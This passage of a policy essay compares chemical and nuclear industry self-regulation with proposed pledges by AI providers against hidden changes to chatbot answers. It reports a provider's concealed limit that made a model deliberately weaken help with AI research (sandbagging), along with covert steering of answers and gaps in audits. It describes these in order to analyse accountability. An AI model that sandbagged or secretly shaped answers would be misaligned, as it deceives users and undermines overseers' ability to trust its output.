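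King and Lenox tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used reports that factories had to file with the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, as were large and well-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After the program began, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the analyses they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the program may not have slowed members' improvement, but there is no sign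 that it sped it up. Emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so the program could have seemed effective to anyone who looked only at members' progress.

Members may have looked dirtier in the study partly because they reported their emissions more carefully, and the program also covered matters King and Lenox didn't measure, such as preparing for accidents. Still, membership didn't show that a company was clean. Heavy polluters could use it as cover, much as manipulators do in the last row of the table above.

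### How nuclear operators policed each other

Nuclear operators had more success. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at every plant. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the results as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the operators' sense that a serious accident at the worst plant could threaten all of them.

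The companies INPO judges also fund it, as *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes, but it found ways to put pressure on them. Its first chief executive was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an outstanding safety record. In a closed session at an annual conference, INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of operators from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, and none of them wants to be last in front of their peers.

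INPO could also report a plant to the government. According to King and Lenox, it twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Rees drew on more than 100 interviews, but every American operator joined INPO, so he could not compare members with non-members. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that the accident also led to more regulation and tougher enforcement, which could account for some of the improvement.

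King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, say INPO worked better than Responsible Care partly because it covered few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and a government agency could punish offenders. A handful of companies also run the leading AI models, but regulation doesn't limit competition between them in the same way. A chatbot provider can quickly gain a rival's users, whereas an electric utility won few customers when another company's reactor melted down.

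The United States also has no agency that licenses chatbots or inspects their instructions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a regulator similar to the one for aviation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, reports that it could require tests and audits and block models that fell short on public safety. It would resemble the nuclear commission, but would need a wider remit to deal with hidden advertising.

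AI companies' conduct is also harder to measure than pollution. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care because the law made factories report their emissions whether or not they had joined. Nobody keeps such a record of hidden changes to chatbots' answers, so a pledge could fail for years without anyone outside the companies knowing.

### What companies and lawmakers have already done

Forethought's proposed pledge against undisclosed rules comes closest to what a joint commitment would need, but it covers only changes that the provider applies conditionally while the model is answering. It would have allowed the word limit in Claude Code, because that limit applied to everyone, and would also allow a provider to train a concealed aim into a model.

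The "system spec" could close some of these gaps because it would cover the whole product. Forethought admits that such voluntary measures offer only "rather weak" protection until third parties can verify them. When Forethought made the proposal, no AI company had clearly made such a pledge.

Companies have so far mostly written rules for their models. Under the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude, the model should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (deliberately doing worse than it can). Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5 made the product do what Claude was supposed to avoid. Forethought considers this a plausible breach of the commitment, but the constitution was a standard for Claude's behavior, and Anthropic could override that behavior from outside the model.

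OpenAI's Model Spec, updated in October 2026, leaves a similar gap. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the spec's five central values, including being honest and transparent. The spec is the only source of root-level instructions, which users and developers can't override, but OpenAI can still give the model lower-level instructions, and these could be secret. The router that switched ChatGPT users to another model in 2025 could still do this even if both models were perfectly honest.

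The companies have also signed a joint agreement on other dangers. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published an accord he had signed with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) describes its four parts: internal controls on models, a team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. The controls are meant to prevent dangers such as models hacking into other systems. The reported terms don't mention undisclosed changes to answers.

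Under the accord, auditors check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended," so they could easily miss a hidden rule that the company itself wanted.

Trump called the accord "morally binding." He also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That sounds like INPO, but nobody announced a way to enforce the accord, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) adds that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they agreed to.

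The companies in the accord have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January. These promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A government task force oversees the work and has told companies to report incidents, warning that it won't tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord does at least show that competitors will sign a common text. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could discuss covert shaping at those meetings if they want to.

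The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban might cover a hidden instruction that steered people into ruinous investments, but it probably wouldn't cover a deliberately weak answer about chip design or an instruction that sent a tourist to a slightly more expensive hotel in Seoul.

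Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter commits them to assess the risk of harmful manipulation and to give the EU's AI Office a report that includes the model's system prompt. Officials could therefore spot a suspicious instruction, but the code doesn't entitle users to be told whenever a provider changes the answers they get.

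| Measure | Who has accepted it | What it covers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's pledge | No major provider so far | Hidden rules that alter some answers | Staff could report breaches |
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic | How Claude should behave | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI | How its models should behave | OpenAI |
| White House accord | Six companies | Controls on dangerous behavior by models | Nobody |
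| EU manipulation ban | Binding on companies in the EU market | Deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm | Public authorities, with fines |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | Risk assessments and reports to officials | The AI Office, through the Act |

None of the measures in force requires a company to tell users about every deliberate change to their answers.

A public pledge could have legal force in the United States even without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises. If a provider signed a precise pledge and then secretly altered answers, the FTC would have a much clearer case than if the provider had promised nothing. That risk might keep some manipulators from signing, so a signature would be some evidence of honesty. A vague promise to be trustworthy would do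 little to deter them, because a company could argue that it had never broken it.

### Secret safeguards, competition law and shared blame

Providers can reasonably object that secrecy makes some safeguards harder to evade. A pledge could let companies keep the triggers secret as long as they told users that the safeguard existed and what it did. The pledge could also require a refusal or a visible fallback instead of a deliberately weakened answer, though companies might then have to block more harmless requests, as Anthropic argued in defense of its hidden limit.

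A general exception for security would be too broad. Anthropic had safety reasons for limiting Fable 5's help with AI research, so it could have claimed the exception for the case that led Forethought to propose a pledge. A safer exception would require an outside assessor to approve each secret rule and publish how many there are and roughly what share of answers they affect.

Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals that agree on how to run their products may break it. A promise to disclose paid recommendations should be fairly safe because each company can still sell them. Regulators might object to a promise never to sell them, even if it pleased users, because it would remove one way the companies compete. Companies also shouldn't read each other's private rules, which could reveal plans for new products.

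Punishing a member is also difficult because, as King and Lenox note, antitrust law often limits the penalties an industry can impose. They suggest leaving sanctions to "informed outsiders" and mention the independent board that rates films for Hollywood's trade association. A similar body could inspect each AI provider separately and withdraw its approval from any that broke the pledge, so that no company would have to judge a competitor.

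The FTC also enforces competition law, and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman helps lead the group overseeing the White House accord. The companies could therefore ask him early on which terms would raise competition-law problems, but his approval wouldn't protect them from private lawsuits.

A pact could also make spillover worse. Users who had barely connected two providers would learn that both had signed the same promise and passed the same check. Suppose another member, company D, passes the check, and a newspaper then reveals that it was covertly shaping answers. The user from the earlier example may decide that the check misses 60 percent of manipulators, not 20. Her suspicion of B would rise from 15 to 34 percent, even if she did not change her estimate of how common covert shaping is in the industry. An honest provider that could have proved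 its conduct separately might regret having joined.

The damage would depend partly on who caught D. If the pact's own auditor found the hidden rule and announced it, users would have some evidence that the check works. INPO was willing to report a member to the government, while the chemical association had expelled nobody. AI companies would have to authorize their auditor to expose a member before any of them knew which member that would be.
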